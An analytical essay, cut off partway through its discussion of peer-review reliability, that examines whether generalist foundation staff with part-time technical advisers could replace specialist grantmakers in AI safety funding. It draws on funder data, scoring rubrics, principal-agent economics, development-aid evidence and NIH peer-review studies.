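# Can general grantmaking expertise substitute for technical knowledge in funding AI safety research?

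## The proposal and how AI safety grants are made

Technical AI safety research studies how AI systems behave and how to make them reliable, understandable and controllable. A researcher might try to read a model's internal activity for signs of deception, or check whether a model behaves differently when it can detect that it is being tested. Work on laws, treaties and company rules is classed separately, as AI governance or policy. AI companies do a good deal of the technical research, and charitable foundations, which give money away for public purposes, fund much of the rest. Program officers are the foundation employees who find, investigate and recommend grants.

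In June 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, who had run the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, argued that the foundations funding AI safety employed almost nobody who had learned grantmaking at a conventional foundation. In a follow-up comment he asked whether these foundations could split the job, with experienced foundation staff working full time on "budgets and org charts and performance targets" and part-time advisers handling the details of the research.

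Green-Lowe made the proposal in response to a complaint about hiring. He had told understaffed funders to hire more people, and a commenter replied that very few competent people want to make grants full time. Many will advise or work ten hours a week, the commenter said, but a funder still has to spend a long time checking a part-timer's judgement, gets about a quarter of a full-time employee's hours, and tends to lose that person sooner. Green-Lowe wondered how much of this shortage came from expecting every recruit to already be fluent in technical AI safety. People who could work at Anthropic, an AI company, or at ARC, a research non-profit, would be hard to recruit, whereas conventional philanthropy already has a profession of full-time grantmakers.

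In this paired model, the full-time grantmaker is a generalist, someone skilled in running and assessing grants who has no research-level knowledge of the field. A technical adviser, usually a working researcher, answers scientific questions for a few hours a week but does not run the grant. The model is meant to remove the need for a specialist, a grantmaker who knows the field well enough to judge its research unaided. Green-Lowe posed the idea as a question ("If not, why not?") and did not say how many advisers a funder would need or who would decide when they disagreed.

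The proposal is in tension with another argument Green-Lowe made that month. His main complaint was that funders neglected political advocacy because they came from research and were more comfortable with it. Funders did consult outside political experts, but Green-Lowe thought this was a poor substitute for employing them. Many of the consultants were junior, and nobody had to write down a reason for ignoring their advice. A program officer could ignore a consultant without consequence, whereas overruling a manager could hurt a career. He therefore wanted funders to employ political experts full time. None of these objections is specific to politics, so if they hold, they also count against hiring machine-learning researchers by the hour. Technical advice may fare better, since an adviser can point to a flaw in an experiment more easily than to a poor understanding of Congress, but anyone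 defending the paired model has to make that case.

### The census of five funders

For evidence on staffing, Green-Lowe compiled a census from LinkedIn profiles and staff biographies. It covered the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, Macroscopic Ventures and the largest of them, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving that November.

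He first counted political experience. One person definitely had expertise in advocacy, five might have had it, and ten had some incidental exposure. Weighting these groups at 100%, 50% and 15% gave him the equivalent of five experts. A similar calculation gave 19 people with a background in academic-style research, or nearly four for every expert in advocacy.

Green-Lowe's next count bears on the paired model. He looked for people with philanthropic experience outside effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good and has close ties to most of these funders. He found six people with some. One had been a mainstream charity's chief development officer for a decade, most likely raising money. Three had spent a few years at mainstream non-profits, and two had briefly held roles there that seemed unrelated to grants. As far as he could tell,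 none of the six had ever made grants for a conventional foundation.

That finding is probably close to right for mid-2025. Green-Lowe sent a draft to all five funders a week before publication, and he says their corrections didn't change the main point. But he left out the Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous recommenders, and where he could tell staff apart he concentrated on those who handled governance grants. He also left out people who worked on other causes, including Carl Robichaud of Longview, who had spent a decade running nuclear security grantmaking at the Carnegie Corporation, a very conventional foundation. His category of "academic-style research" included policy writers and some recent graduates, so the 19 doesn't show how many people could judge a machine-learning experiment. A tally of careers also can't show that the grants were worse.

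Green-Lowe had a stake in the argument because Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic and the Long-Term Future Fund had all turned his organisation down, and it stopped operating for lack of money. A former employee later wrote that the Center had hired too quickly and put people in roles that did not suit them, and that two founding team members had left early. But Green-Lowe also had practical experience with the written scoring rubrics he wanted AI safety funders to adopt, having spent five years refereeing annual competitions for homelessness funding in about 30 counties.

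Green-Lowe's own case was entirely political. Open Philanthropy's rejection letter praised the Center's policy thinking but doubted its "political aptitudes". He did cite one research organisation, Apart Research, which had complained that Open Philanthropy engaged with it only to a limited extent and that it missed the chance to answer the funder's doubts. That complaint concerns time and attention. A funder could have all the faults Green-Lowe alleged about advocacy and still judge technical research well.

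### Who gives the money, and how much

Donors gave about $9 million for AI safety work in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours. They now give far more. The figures in the table come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which Manifund, a small funding platform, keeps up to date. Many of them are best guesses from public information, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another.

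| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | How most grants begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Own research, some open calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | No application route for AI safety |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Own research, occasional calls |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Own research |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | No unsolicited requests |
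| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Applications |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Applications |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | No open application |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Calls for proposals |
| Four smaller funders | $7m | $33m | Mostly applications |

The rows add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving, which mainly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, accounts for more than half of the total in both years, so its staffing choices matter more than those of all the other funders combined.

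These totals cover far more than technical research. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation's technical AI safety team gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million in 2025 for a wider category that also includes security and training new people. The organisation committed $352 million in that category in August 2026 alone.

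More than three quarters of the money expected in 2026 comes from funders that mostly seek out projects themselves, so a plan built around reviewing applications would fit poorly with how most of it is granted. Technical research may be a partial exception, because an open call for proposals contributed substantially to Coefficient Giving's 2025 growth in that area.

### Five tasks in one decision

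A decision to fund research bundles together jobs that call for different knowledge. Suppose three researchers want $600,000 over eighteen months to build a detector that reads a language model's internal activity and flags answers the model has represented as false. The proposal is invented, but it would put ordinary questions in front of a funder:

1. Choosing directions. Is lie detection worth money at all, compared with, say, better tests for dangerous abilities?
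2. Finding or creating projects. Did the best team apply? If nobody good applied, whom could the funder talk into doing it?
3. Judging technical merit. Would the experiment show what the applicants expect it to show? If they train the detector on answers that a model gave after an instruction to lie, it may have learned only to recognise the instruction.
4. Judging the organisation. Can these three hire people, keep accounts and stand each other for eighteen months?
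5. Monitoring and renewal. After a year the detector works on one model and fails on another. Has the project failed, or has it found something worth another year's money?

A funder can decide much of what it will support before any proposal arrives, by choosing research directions. Early in 2025, Coefficient Giving concluded that more capable models had made experimental safety work easier, and that the field now lacked money and people more than it lacked promising lines of research. It then published a call listing the directions it wanted to fund. Reaching that conclusion required knowledge of the research that reviewing applicants' budgets could not have provided.

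On finding projects, Sophie Kim's *What's wrong with grantmaking* (2026) defines passive grantmaking as evaluating proposals. In active grantmaking the funder decides what work is missing and then finds or recruits people to do it. The grantmakers in the guide from 80,000 Hours do a lot of this. They look for leads at conferences, or read new work and ask its authors what they would do with a million dollars. One made an international trip to persuade a researcher to leave a corporate job and help run a safety organisation. (The guide draws on interviews with staff at Coefficient Giving, which is also the charity's main funder, so it describes that funder's habits best.)

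80,000 Hours divides the assessment of a proposal into the project and the people. Knowledge of the field helps a grantmaker judge the project more than the people. Experience hiring or building teams is a better sign that a grantmaker can judge people. In a composite example from the guide, an applicant's last project collapsed because they screamed at their subordinates, but they have since taken anger management training and seem to get on with their new team. A good program officer from any field could weigh that history. But assessing the applicant also means judging whether they are a strong researcher, and 80,000 Hours thinks that requires background knowledge.

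After awarding a grant, a funder may be in contact with the grantee anywhere from once a year to every other week. The funder may also have promised more money if the grantee reaches certain milestones, and someone then has to decide what counts as reaching them.

In Green-Lowe's comment, the generalist assesses the organisation and the adviser assesses the technical merit. Green-Lowe doesn't say who chooses directions, searches for projects or decides on renewals. Presumably the generalist does all three, since they are there all week.

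### Substitutes, complements and funding well

General grantmaking skill could improve decisions even if technical knowledge matters a great deal, so the question is whether the two are substitutes or complements in the economic sense. Suppose a funder has general grantmaking skill G and technical knowledge T, and makes decisions of quality Q. If skill and knowledge are perfect substitutes, then Q = aG + bT for some positive weights a and b, and enough G can make up for any lack of T. If they are strict complements, then Q = min(G, T), and adding to one doesn't help when the other is scarcer. Real grantmaking surely lies somewhere between these cases, and probably at a different point for each of the five tasks.

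The census provides only limited evidence on this question. If Green-Lowe was right that G was very low in 2025, a few hires from conventional foundations would have improved decisions under the first formula. They would also have improved decisions under the second if G was scarcer than T. This does not mean that funders could safely let T fall. Under the second formula, a funder that replaced specialists with generalists could end up making worse decisions than before.

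The paired model keeps T but changes how a funder gets it. Even an excellent adviser can't help if the generalist doesn't recognize that a question is technical, or asks it after the decision. AI safety funders have used part-time experts before. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, relied on a rotating staff of part-time grantmakers, who usually included people actively working in AI safety, according to *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*. But those grantmakers evaluated and scored the grants themselves, whereas an adviser in the paired model would give an opinion to the generalist.

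In practice, it is nearly impossible to compare these arrangements by how much safer their grants made AI. Campos and Schiff point out in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that some of the dangers may appear only in the future, which leaves funders with little feedback on their strategy. Green-Lowe similarly argued that a funder of bed nets can learn which grants worked by watching malaria rates fall, while a funder of AI governance may never find out. Technical research provides more feedback, because other researchers can rerun an experiment within months and funders can see whether an AI company adopts a monitoring method. These signs show whether the research was sound and whether anyone used it, but not whether it was the research that most needed doing.

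Signs that a grant has worked can take years to appear, if they appear at all. In 2019 Coefficient Giving, under its old name, gave $250,000 to what its chief executive describes as a side project by some students, a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The first cohort under the name MATS had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full time in the field. Coefficient Giving chose this example itself, and funders choose their successes, so it is poor evidence of the funder's average judgement. It does show how little either kind of expertise had to go on, because there was no permanent team for a generalist to assess and no experiment for a specialist to check.

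If a handful of grants like that one produce most of the value, a funder's rate of failed grants is a poor measure of its performance, since it can keep the rate low by never backing anything unusual. Delay also does harm. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes funding held up by a shortage of people to vet opportunities. A Coefficient Giving officer told 80,000 Hours about two researchers leaving a major AI lab who both had other job offers and would probably not have founded their organisation if the money had come later. A fair test of a staffing arrangement therefore has to include the good projects it missed and the weeks it took, as well as the quality of what it funded. The missed projects are the hardest to count because most of them leave no record.

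## What budgets, organisation charts and performance targets tell a funder

Due diligence is the checking a funder does of an applicant's finances, governance, legal standing and management before making a grant. Foundation staff can do most of it without knowing any machine learning. The invented lie-detector project, in which three researchers want $600,000 over eighteen months, illustrates how much a funder can learn from these checks.

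The request comes to about $133,000 per person per year, which has to cover salaries, payroll taxes, rent and computing. Someone who has read a few hundred budgets will notice if this one omits computing, starts salaries four months before anybody begins work, or pays rent to one of the founders. But they won't know whether the experiment needs $20,000 of computing or $200,000, and an error there could do about as much damage to the project as fraud.

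Reserves are easier to judge. An organisation that has $150,000 it can spend freely and costs $50,000 a month to run can last three months if a grant arrives late. This matters in a field with few funders, where Apart Research had to raise money at the last minute in 2025. A program officer who asks about reserves early can pay sooner, or can refuse while the applicant still has time to look elsewhere.

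A generalist would ask who could dismiss the director, whether the board includes anyone who isn't a friend of the founders, and whether the group's legal status allows what it plans to do. An organisation chart might show that nine people report to one overworked founder, or that only one engineer can run the code. Applicants have a reason to flatter themselves, so grantmakers also talk to people who have worked closely with them, according to 80,000 Hours. A generalist can hold those conversations. Grantmakers can help fix some weaknesses. One Coefficient Giving officer has headhunted board members for grantees, and another grantmaker helped a first-time chief executive find a performance coach.

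The limits of general grantmaking expertise are clearest with milestones. A generalist can confirm that a team released its lie detector for language models in month nine, as promised. But the team will have met that milestone even if the detector has only learned to recognise the instruction to lie, rather than lying itself.

### Overhead ratios and results

These checks mostly give a funder reasons to refuse a grant, or to repair an organisation before funding it. They may not help a funder choose between two applicants who both pass. Researchers have tested this directly for one check, the overhead ratio, which is the share of a charity's spending that goes on administration and fundraising. Donors have often read a low ratio as a sign of efficiency.

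Coupet and Berrett (2019), in *Toward a valid approach to nonprofit efficiency measurement*, tested ways of measuring nonprofit efficiency on Habitat for Humanity, a US charity whose local affiliates provide houses for low-income buyers. They could compare the affiliates because they all do much the same job and their houses can be counted. The researchers collected spending figures and numbers of houses for 666 affiliates, then ranked them by overhead and by two methods from the economics of efficiency. Data envelopment analysis compares each affiliate with the best performers among those using similar resources. Stochastic frontier analysis estimates the most an affiliate could produce with its resources, and is meant to separate inefficiency from bad luck.

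Coupet and Berrett concluded that the overhead ratio might measure how top-heavy a charity is, but that it doesn't measure efficiency. Coupet told NC State University that the ratio leaves out what organisations are doing with their resources and what they achieve with the money that isn't overhead. For example, one affiliate might spend $1 million with 10% overhead and provide six houses, while another spends the same amount with 25% overhead and provides nine. The second has the worse ratio, but it spends $111,000 per house, including overhead, compared with $167,000 for the first.

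Judging charities by their overhead can also harm them. The Conversation's *Nonprofits that scrimp on overhead aren't necessarily better than those spending more* describes charities that are tempted to go without things they need, such as new computers, to look lean. Charity Navigator, which rates US charities for donors, still prefers to see at least 70% of spending go on programmes. But it awards no extra points for going above 70%, because it sees no evidence that doing so leads to more impact. It seems right to use most due diligence this way, setting a minimum, looking hard at any organisation that falls below it, and ignoring differences above it.

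Nobody has settled on a replacement for the overhead ratio, even for house-building. For *Exploring Efficiency Metrics in Nonprofits*, Berrett (2025) went back to Habitat and interviewed 36 of its leaders about what efficiency meant in practice. Efficiency would be harder still to measure at a safety research group, since nobody can count findings the way Habitat counts houses. The ratio is also less reliable there, because one accountant might class an engineer who keeps the computers running as research and another might class the same engineer as overhead.

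### What grantees notice about program officers

Much of a good program officer's contribution never appears in the accounts. *Relationships Matter* (Buteau, Glickman and Leiwant, 2017) compares how much grantees' ratings varied with the individual officer and how much with the foundation. It uses survey data from the Center for Effective Philanthropy, a US non-profit that surveys grantees about their funders. The data cover 11,234 responses about 508 officers at 61 foundations, collected between 2005 and 2015. The researchers credited the officer if the officer accounted for more than 60% of the variation that officer and foundation together explained.

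By that rule the officer mattered more than the foundation for the overall relationship, for how helpful grantees found the application and reporting processes, and for help with grantees' problems. At some foundations one officer's grantees gave ratings near the top of the whole dataset and a colleague's gave ratings at the very bottom, often to the surprise of the foundation's leaders. Officer and foundation counted about equally for understanding of the grantee's field. (The 60% is a share of the explained variation only, so it doesn't show how large the officer's influence was in absolute terms.)

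A second analysis used answers from 17,248 grantees of 86 foundations in 2016 and 2017, about two thirds of those invited. It measured the strength of the relationship between funder and grantee with a score that combined fairness, responsiveness, ease of raising problems, and clear and consistent communication. Five factors explained 63% of the variation in this score. The two strongest were the funder's understanding of the grantee and its context, with a standardised coefficient of 0.35, and transparency, with 0.32. If understanding rose by one standard deviation and the other factors stayed the same, the relationship score would rise by about a third of a standard deviation. A helpful selection process and openness to grantees' ideas each had a coefficient of 0.12, and pressure on applicants to change their priorities had a coefficient of −0.11.

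This is somewhat encouraging for the paired model. "Understanding" averaged seven survey questions, only one of which was about the grantee's field. The others covered topics such as the grantee's goals, its challenges and the needs of the people it serves, which a generalist who listens well could learn. A generalist can also learn some field knowledge. Jackie Hausman, one of eleven highly rated officers whom Buteau and colleagues interviewed, handled research grants on inflammatory bowel disease and described visiting grantees to learn what scientific problems they faced, going to conferences, and asking companies and other funders about the state of the research. Another of the eleven, Jamie Allison, sends grantees a draft of what the board will read about them and asks whether it is accurate. A generalist writing up an experiment they only partly understand could do the same, although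 applicants have little reason to correct a mistake in their own favour.

But these are grantees' opinions. The same people rated both the relationship and the five factors, so those who liked their program officer may have rated everything higher. Applicants who got no money did not take part. An officer could score highly on this measure and still fund research that produces no useful knowledge. The surveys do show that general skill varies considerably between officers and that grantees notice the difference.

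### Green-Lowe's case for rubrics

The scoring rubrics that Green-Lowe wanted funders to adopt are written lists of criteria, with a set number of points for each. In the homelessness competitions he refereed, a rehousing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged, up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to 2 for helping them raise their incomes. If a quality couldn't be measured with a number, the rubric described it in several parts, each with its own points. Independent judges scored those parts, and the organisers averaged their marks, ranked the applications and published the scores. Federal law required the procedure, but Green-Lowe says that people from churches, hospitals and private foundations found it normal.

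Green-Lowe argued that a written rubric forces a funder to decide what it cares about most. A judge who wants to favour a friend has to lie about something specific, which he said most people who work for charities dislike doing. Applicants can also see what a funder expects. Green-Lowe thinks that if he had known in 2023 what his donors wanted for their money, he might have turned it down. He put the cost of designing and explaining rubrics at about half a percent of the money granted, or $600,000 a year for Open Philanthropy's AI governance work. He was not satisfied with a single overall score, such as the Long-Term Future Fund's scale from −5 to +5, because it only turned a subjective judgement into a number. He would let a funder ignore a rubric's total as long as somebody wrote down why.

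One grantmaker objected that applicants would game the targets. If a funder scored advocacy groups on how many congressional meetings they held, a group could raise its score by meeting junior staffers who had no influence. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people have a reason to aim at it.

Green-Lowe replied that the funder should then score the quality of the meetings too, and keep adding factors until the total roughly matched what it wanted. Restaurants know in advance what food inspectors will check, and for most of them the easiest way to pass is to clean the kitchen. At homeless shelters, he counted the people sleeping in beds and checked that the beds were clean and big enough. He thought gaming a five-page rubric for a million-dollar grant would usually be more trouble than it was worth.

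I expect the disagreement to depend on how easy the second check is. Anyone can inspect a bed, but the equivalent check for the lie detector is finding out whether it responds to lies or to instructions, which the generalist can't do.

### When rewarding one task damages another

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out what follows when an employer can measure only part of a job. In the simplest version of the model in Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, a worker divides effort t among several tasks at a personal cost C(t), and the employer gains a benefit B(t). The employer sees only noisy signals of effort, x = t + ε, and pays a wage αx + β. The number α sets how strongly pay depends on measured performance. The best contract maximises

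B(t) − C(t) − ½rαᵀΣα,

given that the worker will choose whatever effort suits them under that contract. The last term is the cost of making the worker's income depend on luck: r is their dislike of risk and Σ describes the size of the measurement errors.

Now let there be two tasks, with the second impossible to measure. The best reward for the first is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)].

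B₁ and B₂ are the value of a little more effort on each task, and σ₁² is the variance of the error in measuring the first. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how fast each task gets more tiring as effort on it increases. C₁₂ is positive when work on one task makes work on the other more tiring, as it does if both have to be done in the same week.

Suppose task 1 is producing things a funder can count, such as papers and software releases, and task 2 is trying to prove one's own detector wrong. Suppose also that r is zero, so the denominator is 1, and that both tasks are worth 1 at the margin. If the tasks don't compete for time, α₁ is 1 and the funder should reward countable work at its full value. If C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the right reward falls to 0.5. If the checking is also worth twice as much as the countable work, the funder should attach no reward to papers and releases, even though it values them and can count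 them perfectly.

One of the paper's examples is a home renovation. The owner can observe whether the builder finishes on time but can't write attention to detail into a contract. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the builder can move effort freely between speed and care, and that a job done without care is worthless. Then even a small bonus for speed leads the builder to put no effort into care, and a fixed fee works best. They also assume that people enjoy work up to a point and will do some of it without a bonus, which is surely true of most researchers.

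This undercuts Green-Lowe's reply for research. Adding factors to a rubric helps with whatever the funder can measure. But if the funder still can't measure one important quality, it has a reason to weaken the rewards for everything that competes with that quality for the grantee's effort. The model also suggests separating the tasks as a partial solution. A funder could set a firm deadline for an engineer to release a dataset and pay a fixed sum for the investigation that uses it.

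Holmström and Milgrom's analysis doesn't fit grantmaking perfectly, because it concerns pay for future work, while a rubric mostly ranks applicants on what they have already done. The difference shrinks once a funder publishes its rubric, as Green-Lowe wanted, and grantees expect to apply for renewal. His rule that staff may overrule the points also weakens the incentive to game them, provided staff can tell when a total is misleading.

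### Targets in development aid

In *When Reporting Undermines Performance*, Honig (2018) examined whether tight control made aid projects less successful, using more than 9,000 projects carried out by nine agencies in 140 countries between 1994 and 2013. The agencies or outside evaluators had rated each project's success, and Honig converted the ratings to a six-point scale. He scored each agency's autonomy from 0 to 1, using international surveys of how the agencies operated. An agency scored high if the politicians overseeing it left it fairly secure and if it tended to give control to people closer to the work. He used a separate index of state fragility as a proxy for how unpredictable each country was.

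A rating of 4 from one agency may not mean the same as a 4 from another, so Honig compared each agency's projects with its own projects elsewhere. All the agencies did worse in less stable countries. For an agency with the lowest autonomy in the sample, the predicted rating was over half a point lower in a country like Nigeria than in one like Armenia. For an agency with the highest autonomy, it was about 0.06 points lower. The pattern held when Honig allowed for whether project staff, an internal evaluation unit or an outsider had rated the project. But the regression can't isolate the effect of performance targets, because it covers only nine agencies, autonomy wasn't randomly assigned, and the autonomy score mixes political security with management style.

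In the mid-2000s the US and British aid agencies, USAID and DFID, both tried to improve the management and finances of local governments in South Africa. USAID sent trainers and counted how many people attended their sessions, which one person involved called counting "bums on seats". The trainers met their attendance targets, but some of the people running the project could see that the training wasn't working. DFID placed advisers in the municipalities for two or three years, let them set their own goals and asked them for written assessments. Honig judged the DFID project only a moderate success, but clearly the better of the two. But the projects differed in more than their reporting, and an adviser who stays for two years would probably achieve more than a visiting trainer under any set of targets.

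In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Honig supports targets for building roads and delivering vaccines, but reports that local control had an advantage in work that is harder to measure, such as improving how a country manages its transport sector. Technical safety research includes both kinds of work. Assembling a test set of 5,000 questions is fairly similar to building a road, but progress is harder to measure when a team is finding out whether a lie detector detects lies. If that team discovers in month four that its method is flawed, it ought to be free to abandon the milestones for months six to eighteen.

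*Actually Navigating by Judgment* (Honig 2020) also recommends the approach to foundations and small charities, although all the projects in the data belonged to aid agencies. The argument also depends on who holds the useful knowledge. In aid, field staff hold it, because they notice things they can't easily put in a report. In a research grant, the researchers hold it, as does a specialist at the foundation to some extent, and a generalist is more like headquarters. The aid evidence therefore gives generalists a reason to use targets sparingly, but no particular reason to trust their own impressions of the science.

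Managers can hold people to account without targets. Ruth Levine, then a program director at the Hewlett Foundation, told Honig that when a new program officer proposed a grant, she looked at "the quality of her reasoning" and didn't ask whether she herself would have made the same choice as the officer. Levine also read grantees' ratings of her officers, but as one of several inputs. A generalist could try this with a research team, though they would need some knowledge of experiments to follow the team's reasoning.

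### Structured and unstructured judgement

None of this justifies the unstructured approach that Green-Lowe complained about. In a 2000 meta-analysis, *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction*, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies that compared experts' overall impressions with simple formulas for predicting health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts did substantially better in only 6% to 16%. Nathan Kuncel and colleagues found a larger difference in a 2013 meta-analysis of hiring. Predictions correlated at 0.44 with actual job performance when a formula combined the information about candidates, and at 0.28 when people combined it in their heads.

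Overruling the formula may also do harm. *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, found that in low-skilled service jobs, managers who more often hired against a test's recommendation ended up with workers who left sooner. Green-Lowe's written exceptions might be less harmful than unrecorded ones, but they should probably be rare.

All these studies concern outcomes that somebody could check later, such as a diagnosis or a worker's performance. Nobody has a comparable record for AI safety grants from which to set the weights. The studies also concern how to combine information once someone has it. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan wrote in 1974 that the trick was to decide "what variables to look at" and then to know "how to add". In the paired model, the adviser still has to supply the mark, but a rubric can do the adding. That could be quite valuable,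 because a generalist who has met a likeable team might otherwise talk themselves out of an adviser's low mark.

### A rubric with a missing score

Suppose a funder awards up to 70 points for organisation and track record and up to 30 for technical merit, and can afford one of two projects. Suppose also that the first two columns of scores are correct.

| | Organisation and track record (of 70) | Technical merit (of 30) | Total | Total if merit is a neutral 15 |
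|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 63 | 5 | 68 | 78 |
| Project B | 49 | 25 | 74 | 64 |

Project B should beat project A by 6 points. A generalist who can't judge the research, and tries to be fair by giving both projects 15 for science, picks A by 14. Giving every applicant the same science mark has the same effect on the ranking as deleting the criterion, so the funder is choosing on the 70 points for management alone, although science is officially worth 30% of the score.

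How much harm a neutral score does depends on the applicants. If well-run groups usually proposed the better experiments, it would seldom change the winner. It does harm when a good idea comes from a new or disorganised team, which is fairly common in a young field.

An adviser can correct this without being very accurate. If the errors in each merit score had a standard deviation of 5 points, B would still win about four times in five. But if a timid adviser moves every merit score halfway towards the middle, A gets 10 and B gets 20, and A wins by 73 to 69 even though the adviser has ranked the research correctly. With the unadjusted scores, B comes out ahead only if merit counts for more than about 23% of the points.

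Adding up the points also treats organisation and science as perfect substitutes, as in the formula Q = aG + bT. That looks wrong for project A, because excellent bookkeeping won't make its result informative if the experiment can't distinguish lying from following an instruction. A funder could instead exclude A by requiring at least 15 out of 30 for merit before adding up the points, but this minimum is useless if the scorer gives every project 15.

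Most real criteria fall partly on each side of the line. Open Philanthropy's published considerations for AI governance grants included an applicant's track record, its awareness of risks, the cost-effectiveness of its budget and its theory of change, meaning its account of how the work would lead to the result the funder wants. Adapted to technical research, and with milestones added, they divide roughly like this:

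| Criterion | What a generalist can score | What requires knowledge of the research |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Whether it adds up and covers the staff and work described | Whether the time and computing are enough for the experiment |
| Track record | Whether earlier projects finished, and what former colleagues say | Whether the earlier results were correct, and how hard they were to get |
| Theory of change | Whether it names the people who would use the result, and whether they confirm it | Whether the result could do what those people need |
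| Risks | Whether the team has planned for delays and departures | Whether publishing the method could help someone misuse it |
| Milestones | Whether each has a date and a visible product | Whether reaching them would mean that the research had worked |

Generalists should leave an entry blank when they can't answer it, and the funder shouldn't rank the project until someone has filled it in. A specialist could also turn some of the right-hand column into questions whose answers a generalist can check. For lie detectors, one question might be whether the team will test the detector on lies that the model told without being told to lie. The specialist would write the question once, and a generalist could apply it to twenty proposals. But it wouldn't catch flaws the specialist hadn't thought of, and applicants who have read it could promise the test without designing a good one.

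## How well part-time reviewers judge research proposals

In the paired model, a part-time adviser scores a proposal's technical merit. Public research agencies have relied on part-time judges for decades through peer review, in which researchers from the same or a nearby field assess a proposal. These reviewers have their own laboratories to run and don't control the money, so their record is the nearest thing to a test of how well technical advisers judge proposals. Much of that record comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research.

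### From proposal to decision

NIH has changed its forms and scales over the years, but for most of the period that researchers have studied, an application went through these steps:

1. Choosing reviewers. NIH sends the application to one of about 200 panels of scientists, according to its subject. Each panel has permanent members and temporary ones.
2. Written reviews. Up to three members read the proposal closely, write comments and give preliminary scores. They consider the significance of the question, the approach, the originality, the investigator and the working environment. NIH asks them to ignore the budget.
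3. Triage. The panel drops the worst-scoring 40% to 50% of applications without discussing them.
4. Discussion. The assigned reviewers present each remaining application to the whole panel, which debates it.
5. Scoring. Every member submits a final score anonymously. NIH averages the scores and turns the result into a percentile, which ranks the application against others that the panel has seen. Low percentiles are good.
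6. Staff decision. Officials fund applications in percentile order until the money runs out, with a few exceptions.

This is close to the division of labour that Green-Lowe proposed. Medical charities run similar committees on a smaller scale. A foundation considering the $600,000 lie detector would probably reduce the procedure to two emails and a phone call. But an adviser who sees one proposal a month has little to compare it with. The generalist would also have to choose the advisers, and so would need to recognise that the proposal calls for somebody who understands experimental design as well as somebody who can read a model's internal activity.

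### Scores and later results

The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) tested whether panels' scores predicted what the research produced. They counted the publications, citations and patents that followed from 137,215 R01s, NIH's main type of grant, funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants scored by the same panel in the same year, to be fair to slow or small fields. A score one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, was associated with 8.8% fewer publications and 19.6% fewer citations.

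A funder doesn't need scientists to count an applicant's papers or look up their university. When Li and Agha controlled for the applicant's publications, citations, degrees, experience, earlier grants and institution, the gap in citations shrank from 19.6% to 14.8%. So roughly a quarter of the scores' predictive power came from facts that anyone could have found on a CV, and the rest presumably came from the reviewers' reading of the proposal. The scores were even better at predicting exceptional work, with a score one standard deviation worse going with 22.1% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1%.

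Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with percentiles of 20 or better but concluded that the scores predicted productivity poorly. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025), a review article, compares the two analyses and reports that the scores were informative for the top 2% but contained almost no signal between 2% and 20%, where NIH usually has to set its funding cutoff. Over the whole top fifth, the scores would correctly rank a randomly chosen pair of one more productive and one less productive grant about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

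Both analyses can be right. The average grant in Li and Agha's data led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A difference of 14.8% is about 43 citations, which is tiny beside the ordinary variation between grants. NIH can still benefit from such a weak signal because it funds thousands of grants, but a foundation choosing between two proposals for lie detectors would hardly notice it.

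Citations are also a questionable measure of success. In *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, Lindner and Nakamura (2015), who worked at NIH's review centre, doubted that citation counts were a good test of the scores. Reviewers belong to the same community as the people who later cite the papers, so shared fashions could make reviewers look better at predicting success than they are. In AI safety, a careful paper showing that a popular detector doesn't work might do more good than its citations suggest. Li and Agha could also only study funded grants, so they couldn't directly check which proposals the panels had wrongly rejected.

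### Agreement between reviewers

Researchers can avoid the problem of measuring success by asking a simpler question, which is whether two reviewers of the same proposal give it similar marks. They usually report reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from consistent differences between proposals. A reliability of 1 would mean that the scores depended only on the proposal, and 0 would mean that they depended entirely on other things, such as who happened to read it. Averaging helps. If a single review has reliability R, the average of n independent reviews has reliability

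Rₙ = nR / [1 + (n − 1)R].

With R = 0.25, three reviewers reach 0.5 and nine reach 0.75, the level that researchers often call good.

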